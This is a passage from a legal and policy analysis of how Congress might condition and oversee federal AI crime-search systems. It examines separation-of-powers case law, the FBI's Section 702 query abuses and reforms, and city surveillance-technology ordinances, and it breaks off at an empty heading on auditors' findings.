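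10. *Working without the system.* The agency shall keep enough investigators to handle 300 mortgage cases a year by hand, and shall work without the system for one week in every quarter.

Item 3 is open to sabotage. An employee who wanted to protect a friend from investigation could disable a safeguard and stop every search for 60 days. The court could end the suspension once the agency had repaired the damage and identified the culprit, but some investigations would suffer in the meantime.

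Item 10 would look wasteful in a good year, because the agency would be paying people to do what software does faster, but it would make the threat in item 4 believable. At 200 hours a case, 300 cases would need about 38 investigators, so if the approval ended, the public would lose at most 200 mortgage prosecutions a year.

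## Constitutional limits on the conditions

Some of the conditions drafted so far would probably fail in court. Congress has wide power to decide what the executive branch may do and which tools it may use. It has much less power to supervise how the branch carries out a law, or to protect the people who do that work from being fired by the president. No court has ruled on an approval like the one for the crime-search system, so the limits have to be drawn from cases about deportation, budget cuts, the firing of postmasters and the seizure of steel mills.

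### Cancelling an approval by vote

If the approval let the Senate Judiciary Committee suspend the crime-search system by majority vote, the committee would have a legislative veto, a power for part of Congress to undo an executive action without passing a new law. Congress had written such vetoes into hundreds of statutes before the Supreme Court made them unenforceable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

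Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation, partly because it would have caused extreme hardship. The House of Representatives then cancelled the suspension by passing a resolution on its own. The Supreme Court held that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which can be done only by a law that passes both chambers and goes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes how the Court soon applied the rule to a veto by both chambers acting together. In 1991 the Court applied it to a board of nine members of Congress who supposedly served only as representatives of airport users. A committee vote that made future searches a crime would be invalid for the same reason.

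Supporters of approvals could argue that no president is entitled to a crime-search system, so Congress may offer one on its own terms. This is their best argument, and it works for most conditions that the executive has to meet. The argument for the veto in *Chadha* was similar. Congress never had to let anyone suspend a deportation, so it could attach a condition when it did. That argument failed because the condition let part of Congress make a new decision later.

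Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes anyway, nearly 1,000 more by the end of 2013, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Agencies may obey them because the committees that hold the vetoes also control their budgets. This gives the vetoes some practical force, but no prosecutor could charge an operator with a crime for ignoring one.

Congress may instead require the agency to give notice and then wait. The Supreme Court described this "report and wait" arrangement with approval in the same case, so requiring an agency to give 15 days' notice before it uses a new AI model is constitutionally safe. Congress can pass a law during the 15 days, though it is more likely just to object. A wait that grows longer when Congress objects is less certain to be constitutional. One statute extends a 30-day wait if both chambers pass a disapproval resolution, to leave time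 for a veto and an override attempt, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on such an extension. Automatic voiding is legally safer than an extension because Congress sets the trigger in the approval itself and takes no further part.

An unconstitutional legislative veto could also do harm, because courts usually strike out the veto and keep the rest of the statute. After INS v. Chadha, the attorney general kept the power to suspend deportations, but Congress lost its check on that power. An agency could likewise keep the crime-search system without the condition that persuaded Congress to allow it. To prevent this, the approval could state that it ends if a court strikes down any condition on a short list. A president who wanted the system would then have a reason to defend those conditions. The list should be short so that one defendant's successful challenge to a minor rule doesn't end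 the whole deployment.

The approval requirement may amount to a one-chamber veto, since either chamber can block a system by doing nothing. Courts have not decided this question, which lawyers have argued about for years over the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve major regulations before they take effect. The bill's defenders reply that approval takes both chambers and the president, as the Constitution requires. The Congressional Research Service thinks the answer may depend on whether Congress is voting on a proposal or on something the agency already has authority to do. O'Keefe's scheme looks fairly strong on this test, because the default ban removes the authority before anyone asks for an approval. It would be weaker if Congress left agencies their existing power to use AI in investigations and only required a vote before each use.

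The deportation cases also show that, for practical reasons, votes on AI systems will have to be rare. A 1948 law required both chambers to approve each suspension of deportation, and within about a year the House Judiciary Committee called this unworkable because the attorney general was sending thousands of cases a year.

### What an office of Congress may do

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the comptroller general, the head of GAO, determine budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court treated the post as part of the legislative branch because Congress can remove the comptroller general. It also rejected the argument that the job was mechanical, reasoning that the comptroller general was executing the law by judging facts and interpreting the statute.

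O'Keefe wants the proposed congressional AI office to be a body that Congress "alone controls". Because of that control, the office could not declare a breach with legal effect. If it decided that a search of opposition donors fell outside the permitted purposes, and that decision ended the approval, Congress's own staff would be interpreting the law and giving the executive an order. The office could instead publish the same finding and leave a court to act on it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority repeated an older view that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate.

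The draft clauses gave GAO some tasks that go further than this.

| Task for GAO | Likely result under *Bowsher* | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system and publish the findings | Valid | No change needed |
| Certify the reporting system before any search begins | Probably invalid | GAO gets 60 days to test it, after which the agency head may proceed with written reasons |
| Receive the hourly hashes, with a suspension if they stop | Uncertain, though it takes no judgement | The inspector general's copy of the hashes decides |
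| Sue over any breach | Doubtful | GAO sues only for records, and the people searched sue over breaches |

The 60-day version is modeled on a law on government contracts. When a losing bidder protests to GAO, the contract generally has to pause until GAO has considered the protest. Two federal appeals courts upheld this in the 1980s, partly because the pause was limited and officials could override it for urgent reasons. The D.C. Circuit later struck down a revised airport board that could delay decisions at its own discretion and that the airport authority could not override. GAO's certification, as drafted, has no time limit and no override, so it looks more like the airport board. The same change would suit the rule that nobody may change the reporting system until GAO has tested it again.

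The Supreme Court described the discretionary power to seek relief in court as at the core of executive authority. A suit for GAO's own access to records is easier to defend, but it could still fail. In 2002 a district judge dismissed GAO's best-known suit of this kind, against Vice-President Cheney, for lack of standing.

### Choosing operators and controlling them

In 1920 President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court sided with the president in *Myers v. United States* (1926), and presidents have relied on the case ever since. But the Court also said in that opinion that Congress creates offices, decides what they do, and sets "reasonable and relevant qualifications" for the people who hold them. Training certificates, personal logins and a limit on each operator's tasks fit comfortably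 within that power.

The more senior a post is, the more doubtful it is that Congress can set qualifications for it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, objected to a 2018 bill that created a board to release old civil rights files. Its *Mandatory Disclosure of Civil Rights Cold Case Records* (2019) concluded that Congress could not impose a long list of qualifications on members whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, or a 60-day deadline for filling vacancies. Operators rank far below such appointees, but members of the board that certifies operators might not, so Congress should attach few conditions to appointments to that board.

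Congress also can no longer count on protecting those members from dismissal. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had allowed it to require that a president have a good reason to remove the heads of some commissions. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court refused to extend this protection to the single director of a consumer-finance agency. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commissioner, in March 2025 because keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the majority, officials who exercise the president's power must be removable at will, because otherwise they do not answer to the president and the president cannot answer to voters. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that the Court has adopted a theory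 of presidential power that it explicitly rejected in 1988.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle the position of lower-ranking officers, and that its reasoning may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. The operator clause relies on that protection when it reserves the work for career employees. A president may be able to weaken it without another court victory. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed to a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands more positions into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal. An agency could therefore keep calling its operators career staff after they had lost the protection that made them harder to pressure. The clause should define a career employee as someone whom the agency may dismiss only for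 cause, and the certificate should lapse if that changes.

Attaching a condition to the search is safer than attaching it to the person who runs it. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. If the outside approver refuses a search of opposition donors, the president may be able to dismiss the approver immediately, but the search remains illegal until another certified person approves it and signs the log. A determined president could keep dismissing people until somebody agreed. In 1973 President Nixon lost the two most senior officials at the Justice Department before a third carried out his order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. The delay and publicity did Nixon great damage.

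The ban on White House requests about particular searches is the part of the operator clause most open to constitutional challenge. The president's argument is that the Constitution gives the executive power to one elected person, and investigators use it on that person's behalf. If the law forbids the president to tell investigators whom to investigate, they answer to nobody voters can remove. The argument gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work, because a president who cannot direct the system may no longer control much of the department.

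Congress would reply that it creates the power to run these searches, so it can define that power to exclude searches aimed at political opponents. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the similar ban on requests for tax audits can bind a president. A duty to log each request is constitutionally safer because it leaves the president free to make the request.

### Military systems

The president has a further argument when a system is military, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Courts usually start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts adopted, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

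| What Congress has said | The president's power | Example with military AI |
|---|---|---|
| It has authorised the action | At its greatest | The army uses an approved system within its conditions |
| It has said nothing | Uncertain | The army uses a system that no statute mentions |
| It has forbidden the action | At its lowest | The army uses a system without an approval, or breaks a condition |

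A default ban would therefore move an unapproved system from the second row to the third, where the president wins only by showing that the matter lies beyond Congress's control. The president did so in 2015, when the Court let him disregard a law about how passports describe Jerusalem because only the president may recognise foreign governments.

Directing a battle already under way is the best candidate for a similar exclusive power over AI weapons. Congress raises and funds the armed forces and makes rules for them, so it can very probably require trained operators and detailed records. Its authority would be weak if it made a commander wait for another department's consent before firing at an incoming missile. Its authority is strongest when troops operate at home, because the Constitution also gives it power over calling out the militia to enforce the law. Between these cases, the limit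 of Congress's power is unclear, and courts seldom get the chance to rule on it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Slaughter* dissent that Jackson's only example of a president losing in the third category was *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has now overruled. This probably doesn't weaken Jackson's test, because the majority itself cited the steel case as a reminder that presidents are not all-powerful.

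### Reports the president does not want to send

A president can accept an approval and treat the reports as optional. Presidents usually do this through a signing statement, a written comment issued when signing a bill. When President Trump signed the civil rights files bill in January 2019, he announced that he would withhold records where necessary to protect executive privilege and would treat the limits on appointments as advisory. President George H. W. Bush made similar objections in 1992 to a law on the records of President Kennedy's assassination. A signing statement does not change the law, but agencies learn from it which parts the president does not intend to follow. A president does not give up the objection by signing the bill, and the Supreme Court remarked in 1983 that presidents quite often sign laws with parts they consider unconstitutional.

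Executive privilege is the president's right to keep certain information confidential. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), but ordered Nixon to hand over White House tapes for a criminal trial. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the privilege broadly, to cover officials' advice to one another, national security secrets, and investigative files, sometimes even after a case has closed.

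On that reading, the reporting clause's random sample of 400 log entries is constitutionally doubtful, because it would show congressional staff the details of real investigations. Counts of searches by offence and district would reveal far less. Congress could answer that it cannot tell whether a law is working without seeing how officials use it, and that its staff would read the entries on secure premises and copy no names. There are few court rulings on such disputes because the two branches have mostly settled them by bargaining. If the sample were not allowed, the inspector general could compare the entries with party registration and send Congress only the totals, but Congress would then have to trust someone whom the president can dismiss.

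Classified information gives the president another argument. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker who was refused a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that the power to control secrets comes mainly from the president's role as commander-in-chief. Executive branch lawyers cite this to argue that Congress cannot decide who sees a secret. But the Court also said that judges are traditionally reluctant to intrude on executive authority over national security unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, which suggests that Congress has some say. A classified annex avoids most of the conflict, but the draft clause requires the number and type of events to be public in every case, and a president might claim the right to classify even those.

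Congress can best protect itself by making the searches depend on the reports, as the breach clause does when it stops new searches until a late report arrives. A president could still withhold a report to keep its contents secret, but would lose the use of the system. The president would object that Congress may not penalize the use of a constitutional right. Congress would reply that it is only declining to extend a permission it never had to give. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has chosen between them in a case like this.

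### Reports that no official reviews

The automation clause requires software to notify Congress of certain breaches and bars officials from delaying or editing the notice. Presidents have resisted requirements like this for decades.

The closest precedent involves reports written by a person. In 2007 Congress told the chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to it directly, "without any prior comment or amendment" by superiors or the White House budget office. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008) concluded that those officials could still read and comment on the drafts, and that the statute could not prevent changes the president's review called for. Within weeks the department told Congress that it would not enforce the clause. The Office of Legal Counsel had objected to similar clauses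 since 1977, and Congress had twice removed them from bills about inspectors general.

These opinions generally settle the matter inside the executive branch, but they come from the president's lawyers and do not bind a court. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never ruled on such a duty. In 1996 the office suggested that courts might uphold one for an agency with limited, domestic responsibilities, though in 2008 it denied having endorsed the idea.

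An automatic notice weakens part of the old objection. The privacy officer made policy, and the president claimed the right to supervise a subordinate who passed opinions to Congress. A notice that gives an entry number, a condition and a time contains no opinion. But the objection also concerned the president's control over secret information, and that part applies whether a person or a machine sends it. It may even be stronger here, because the law would leave no official with the power to stop a dangerous disclosure.

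The bare notice looks easier to defend than the privacy officer's report, because it reveals so little. Congress could strengthen the case for the notice by letting the president personally withhold the condition and the time for security reasons, as long as a notice with only the entry number still goes out. Congress would then know that something had happened and could ask about it.

An AI model's unreviewed conclusion that an investigator lied about a search's purpose would be much harder to defend. The model would have to apply the approval to disputed facts, which is the kind of work that the Court in *Bowsher* called executing the law. A president could fairly insist that some official be accountable for that work. The automation clause largely meets this objection because an employee of the inspector general decides each flag. No court has considered a report that software writes and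 sends by itself.

### What a later Congress can undo

Even if the conditions survive every challenge, a later Congress could undo them, because one Congress cannot bind the next. It could repeal the default ban openly, or it could authorise a system "notwithstanding any other provision of law" deep inside a spending bill, where few members would notice.

Congress could try to prevent later laws from overriding the ban implicitly by providing that no later law approves an AI system unless it mentions the ban by name. Courts would probably give this provision some weight when a later law was ambiguous. But in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court said that a later Congress remains free to depart from such an instruction, even by implication. Special voting procedures are no more durable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the laws that create them usually say that each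 chamber may change its own rules.

Congress can also give power away more easily than it can get it back. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* describes this as a ratchet, because a president has a strong incentive to veto any attempt to take a power back. If a Congress friendly to the president repealed the default ban, a later Congress that tried to restore it would probably face such a veto. A sunset on each approval avoids this problem. The ban itself should have no end date, because the president could otherwise wait for it to expire and veto its renewal.

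## Evidence from federal rules on searching intercepted communications

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act contains most of the conditions that an AI deployment's approval might include, such as operator rules, a purpose limit, audits, reports to Congress and an expiration date. The FBI has worked under some version of these rules since 2008, and the public record of how it broke them is unusually detailed.

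### What the FBI searches

Under Section 702, the government orders American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, approves the programme's rules once a year but not individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), estimates about 350,000 targets in 2025. The FBI receives the communications of about 3% of them. If one of those targets emails someone in Ohio, the FBI gets that email, and its staff can later find it by searching for the Ohioan's name or email address. To tap that person directly, the government would need a court order based on probable cause, so critics see the search as a way around the warrant requirement. The government answers that it already holds the messages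 lawfully and the search collects nothing new. The crime-search system would raise the same dispute, because it would also search data that agencies already hold.

### The purpose standard

Anyone who searches the collection must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must word the search so that it returns little else. For example, an analyst could probably search for an American phone number that they have seen a suspected spy call every week, but could not search for a job applicant just to find out whether the applicant has something to hide.

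For years the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, which audits the searches, disagreed about this standard. EPIC (2022) reported that a senior official in the division blamed the FBI's broader reading on "a fundamental misunderstanding". The court called that reading "unreasonably lenient" in 2021. According to *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a briefing by the civil-liberties group CDT, the court complained in April 2022 that FBI staff, sometimes including managers, still defended searches the auditors had found improper. Staff who break a general standard may believe they are following it, which is another reason to prefer a closed list of permitted uses.

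Until 2024 the FBI could also search the collection for evidence of ordinary crimes. In 2018 Congress required it to get a court order before reading the results of some of these searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that by September 2021 the FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. The FBI had also reported that over three months it made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

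In 2024, Congress banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to address threats to life or to find material that the government must preserve or disclose in a court case. Searches for material to disclose rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the number depends on the amount of litigation, which may well explain the whole increase, but exceptions to a purpose limit still need their own yearly count.

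### Misuses and how they came to light

Audits found no serious problems in the programme's first several years. From about 2016, auditors saw improper searches increase. Many were in "batch jobs", which let a user run a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In October 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

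The worst known cases came to light after that ruling. FBI staff had searched the intercepted communications for information about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and members of Congress. One analyst ran a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The donor search closely resembles the abuse that an approval of the crime-search system would most need to prevent, though no public evidence shows that the analyst had a partisan motive. The analyst thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but according to the court's April 2022 opinion, Justice Department lawyers found enough evidence of this for only eight of the search terms.

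| Misuse | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk vetting of people for damaging information | Justice Department auditors, from about 2016 | About two years until the court ruled against the FBI |
| Search for people arrested at the 2020 protests | Justice Department auditors | Nearly two years until the court's opinion, and nearly three until the public could read it |
| Search for 19,000 campaign donors | Justice Department auditors | Unclear, because the government has not published the date of the search |
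| Searches that included Section 702 data by accident | Justice Department auditors | The FBI changed its software in mid-2021, years after the audits first found widespread errors |
| Searches through an unlogged filter | The Justice Department, in August 2024 | Unknown, because nobody has said when they began |

Auditors inside the executive branch found these problems. The people whose messages the FBI searched generally didn't know about the searches, so they could not have complained. Congress and the court learned of the violations because the department had to report them, though EPIC notes that poor communication between the FBI and the department's lawyers had long delayed reports to the court. This record supports giving auditors access to individual log entries, but the audits came too late to protect the donors' privacy.

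### What changed from 2021

Since 2019, the FBI had required staff to give a written reason each time they searched intercepted communications for information about an American, but they could pick the reason from a menu. The court doubted that this was much use, and stronger rules followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
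| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches, extended in September 2023 to all batch jobs |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff must write the reason in their own words before seeing results, and from September 2023 before searching |
| 2022 | Staff must complete yearly training to keep their access, and the deputy director must approve searches about politicians, candidates and journalists |
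| June 2023 | Repeated careless searches bring escalating penalties, up to loss of access |
| April 2024 | A new law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days |

The 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act also put most of the earlier changes into statute. The FBI has so far let only lawyers give the new approvals, which is stricter than the law requires.

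The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits the 2021 change in the software's default setting with a major reduction in improper searches. Before the change, staff who searched several databases at once often included intercepted messages without realising it. The change did not depend on anyone's judgement or good faith. A crime-search system could likewise exclude sensitive sources, such as intelligence files, from every search unless the operator had a reason to add them.

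The approval rules have a gap that matters for any limit on who may operate a system. The 2024 law bars political appointees from the approval process for batch jobs and politically sensitive searches, but it makes the FBI's deputy director responsible for approving searches about politicians. In March 2025, Dan Bongino, a political commentator who had not been a career FBI employee, became deputy director. The FBI classified the job as a career post, as it had for his predecessors, so the ban on political appointees did not apply. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General identified no violation. A crime-search approval that reserved work for "career employees" could have the same gap, and Congress could narrow that gap by requiring several years of prior service.

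The list of sensitive subjects also omits ordinary campaign donors, so a batch search for 19,000 of them would now need a lawyer's approval but not the deputy director's. The list protects prominent people best, perhaps because members of Congress had the most reason to think of such people.

### How many searches the FBI makes

The published totals have fallen enormously, but they do not all count the same thing.

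| Year to 30 November | Searches for Americans, including repeats | Different search terms used |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Not comparable |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not published on this basis | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not published on this basis | 5,518, plus an unknown number |
| 2025 | Not published on this basis | 7,413, plus an unknown number |

The first column comes from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The second comes from ODNI and, for 2022, from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet.

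The 3.4 million and 200,000 figures are comparable in that both include repeat searches. But an unusual event inflated the 2021 figure. The government said at the time that about 1.9 million of those searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers. Without them, the total would still have fallen by about 87%, from 1.5 million to 200,000. The new default setting probably explains most of the drop. The court compared periods before and after the change and found no other apparent explanation.

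The government then stopped counting repeated uses of the same search term. This reduced the 2022 total by roughly 40%, from about 200,000 to 119,383, without any change in what the FBI did. Comparing the 2021 figure with a later one therefore overstates the effect of the rules.

The method stayed the same after 2022. The total fell by about half in 2023 and by a further 90% in 2024, the year the new law took effect. It then rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. ODNI attributes much of the earlier decline to tighter controls and to staff being cautious about the new rules. Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff have become too cautious and now skip searches that could reveal a threat.

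Even the current method produces odd counts. One person with a passport, two phones and three email addresses can account for six search terms, while thousands of searches with the same term count only once. If a batch job contains 50 terms and one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. Congress should therefore specify the counting method in the approval itself. If the method changes, Congress should require the agency to publish both the old and new figures for a few years.

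### The searches that nobody counted

The totals for 2024 and 2025 also leave out searches made with an "advanced filter," which the FBI did not treat as a search tool. After opening a foreign target's communications, an agent could use the filter to choose someone from a list of people who had been in contact with the target, and then read that person's messages. Choosing an American had the same effect as typing the American's name into a search box.

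Because the FBI did not consider this a search, agents probably did not get a lawyer's approval or write down a reason, and the auditors had nothing to review. The Justice Department's National Security Division learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after Congress passed the new safeguards. The division spent several months deciding whether the filter counted as searching, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. According to Just Security, the division told the court that it lacked the historical data to check whether the searches had been proper.

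Nothing suggests that anyone built the filter to evade the rules, and agents may have seen it as a convenient way to sort messages they had already found. Still, using it bypassed approval, written reasons, audits and public statistics all at once, because each depended on the same definition of a search. A count kept by the database would at least have shown that people were opening messages without a matching log entry.

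### How often auditors found errors

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that about 9.4% of the searches auditors reviewed in 2021 failed the purpose standard. The rate fell to 3.1% in 2022 and to below 1% in the year after April 2024, so most of the improvement came before the 2024 law. In smaller samples that also included other surveillance data, the FBI's own auditors found an error rate of 18% for the year to March 2021 and 4% for the nine months from July 2021.

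In the year after the new law, auditors reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans, and found that 127 broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the purpose standard:

- 37 contained a typing error, so the FBI had no reason to search for the term actually entered;
- 13 were too broad, usually because staff left out a limit that a lawyer had approved;
- 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

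Most of the other violations were searches without the required approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule. The government's more recent fact sheet gives an overall compliance rate of 98.9%.

These are good results, but the auditors' review of every search for an American depended on staff labelling those searches correctly. In 2021, staff mislabelled more than 60,000 searches, and over 90% of those were searches for Americans that had not been labelled as such. After the 2024 law, auditors checked samples of searches labelled as foreign and found 66 that were for Americans, about 0.6% of those they reviewed. One employee using outdated guidance had made 37 of them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also relied on the department's auditors instead of judging individual searches itself, and it examined only one year under the new law.

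The fall in misuse owes more to fewer searches than to more careful ones. CDT estimates that the FBI made over 8,000 improper searches in 2022, which is about 4% of the 200,000 it made that year. In the year after the 2024 law, auditors found 127 among 9,089, or 1.4%. The error rate fell by about two-thirds, while the number of searches fell by more than 95%. (Both totals include repeats, but the later one leaves out the filter.)

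### The failed renewal of 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years, to 20 April 2026. As the date approached, Republican leaders in the House tried to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted. Both failed, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that Congress extended it only to 30 April.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have expanded criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches related to Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up. Both chambers instead passed another short extension, to 12 June (The Washington Times, 2026).

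Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, a further extension failed, and Section 702 expired on 12 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees have since pushed for renewal before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms.

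Surveillance continued after the expiry because the court had approved another year of collection in March 2026, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that the approval will run out on 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not settled whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

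The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American, but that requirement was due to expire by 20 April 2026. Unless one of the short extensions prolonged it, the department can now audit fewer searches while the FBI continues to make them. The rules the court approved in March presumably still apply.

The deadlines still gave Congress leverage. It renewed Section 702 without substantive changes in 2012, but added rules on searches in 2018 and many more in 2024, after the court had documented widespread violations. The Patriot Act's deadlines followed the same pattern.

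### Whether the reforms were enough

Supporters of the reforms can point to large improvements where the rules were most specific. Batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when a lawyer's approval became mandatory for every batch job, auditors have found only two batch searches that failed the purpose standard. Among politically sensitive searches in the year after the 2024 law, they found none that failed that standard, although nine lacked the required approval. PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, concluded that pre-approval had helped reduce violations.

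The government also argues that Section 702 is too valuable to put at risk. It claims that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). But that figure reflects the value of the whole collection, most of which the FBI never receives, so it is weak evidence for the value of searching the collection for information about Americans.

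Opponents want a judge to approve these searches. Guariglia (2026) argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should let Section 702 lapse unless it added a warrant requirement. The House had rejected such a requirement by one vote in 2024. Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral judge's approval however few searches the FBI makes. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that searching the collected messages is a separate event from collecting them and needs its own constitutional justification. A trial judge later found the searches in that case unconstitutional.

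A judge's independence is also harder to remove in a reorganisation than that of the offices that check the FBI, which can lose staff and status without a vote in Congress. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and no longer have its own senior leader. The person in that post resigned the next month.

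The objection that requiring warrants would overwhelm the court has weakened as searches have become rarer. According to Just Security, most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, which would remove 62% to 98% of the applications. With 7,413 search terms in 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications. The court issued 278 orders based on probable cause that year, so the extra work could be modest or as much as ten times its present load of such cases. Several search terms may belong to one person, which would lower the number of applications.

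A warrant requirement would suit some searches badly. At least 786 of the search terms in 2025 concerned people the FBI was mainly trying to protect, such as possible victims of hacking. A judge would have no probable cause to believe that a victim was a foreign agent, so the law would need an exception for victims. The FBI's failure to seek the court orders that Congress required in 2018 also shows that a warrant rule helps only if staff recognise when they need a warrant. Staff would probably have used the filter without a warrant too, since the lawyers had overlooked it.

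The internal reforms seem to have greatly reduced careless searches, but they have barely been tested against a deliberate political search. A warrant requirement would be a stronger barrier to such a search, because an analyst would need evidence about each of the 19,000 donors. It would still not stop the selective search in the mortgage example, where every suspect was guilty.

### What carries over to an AI that searches continuously

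The lesson of the default setting applies almost completely to AI systems. An AI system can search only the data it can reach, so keeping sensitive sources out by default protects people however fast the system works. Software that runs exactly the search a lawyer approved could also prevent many of the errors that auditors still find, including most typing errors and forgotten limits.

Approving each search individually would work less well for AI. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of the 9,089 searches in the year after the 2024 law, that would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time job. At the same pace, a million searches a year would need more than a hundred lawyers. The agency would be tempted to let one approval cover many searches, as in the early batch jobs. An AI that searches continuously is much like a batch job that never ends, and one mistaken instruction could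 affect everyone in the database before an auditor reviewed it.

The requirement to write a reason worked partly because it made staff think before they searched, and that benefit disappears if an AI writes the reasons. An FBI analyst who fears a penalty such as losing access may search less, but software will continue at full speed unless its operator stops it. Since most of the fall in misuse came from fewer searches, Congress should not expect the same rules to reduce misuse as much when an AI does the searching.

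The 2024 rules apply when someone uses a term, such as a name or phone number, to retrieve messages. But an AI could read every message as it arrived, summarise the suspicious ones and name an American in the summary, though nobody had entered that name. An approval should therefore count it as a search whenever the system retrieves, ranks or summarises information about an identifiable person, even if no operator asked about them.

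## Evidence from city laws on police surveillance technology

The FBI searched Section 702 data for years before Congress wrote most of the rules for those searches. More than 20 American cities and counties have tried the reverse order, which O'Keefe prefers. Their laws require elected representatives to vote before the police use a new surveillance tool. These laws are the closest existing parallel to his proposal, and auditors have already examined the results of some of them.

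Seattle passed an early surveillance technology law in 2013. It required city departments to get the council's approval for guidelines on how and when they would use surveillance equipment, and who would use it, according to Stevenson's *Seattle Surveillance Ordinance Memo* (2016). *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a survey of such laws by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that almost all of them require a vote by elected representatives and many require annual reports. Several let people sue over violations, and three localities let courts exclude the resulting evidence.

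### How San Francisco approves a technology

San Francisco's law dates from June 2019. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025), an audit by the city's chief financial officer, describes the procedure during the period it examined. A department that wanted a tool first answered questions to determine whether the law applied. If it did, the department wrote an impact report explaining how it would use the tool and its data. The city's technology committee used the report to develop a use policy, which says what the department may use the tool for, who may see the data and how long the department may keep it.

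The department and the committee then posted both documents online at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, considered them. The Board could adopt the policy only if it found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the policy would protect civil liberties. An adopted policy had the force of law. The department then had to report every year on how it had used the tool and whether the tool had worked. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue if the city failed to correct it within 30 days of a written complaint.

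This is close to an approval as O'Keefe imagines it. The one large difference is that a department that already had a tool in 2019 could keep using it until the Board ruled on its policy.

### What the auditors found

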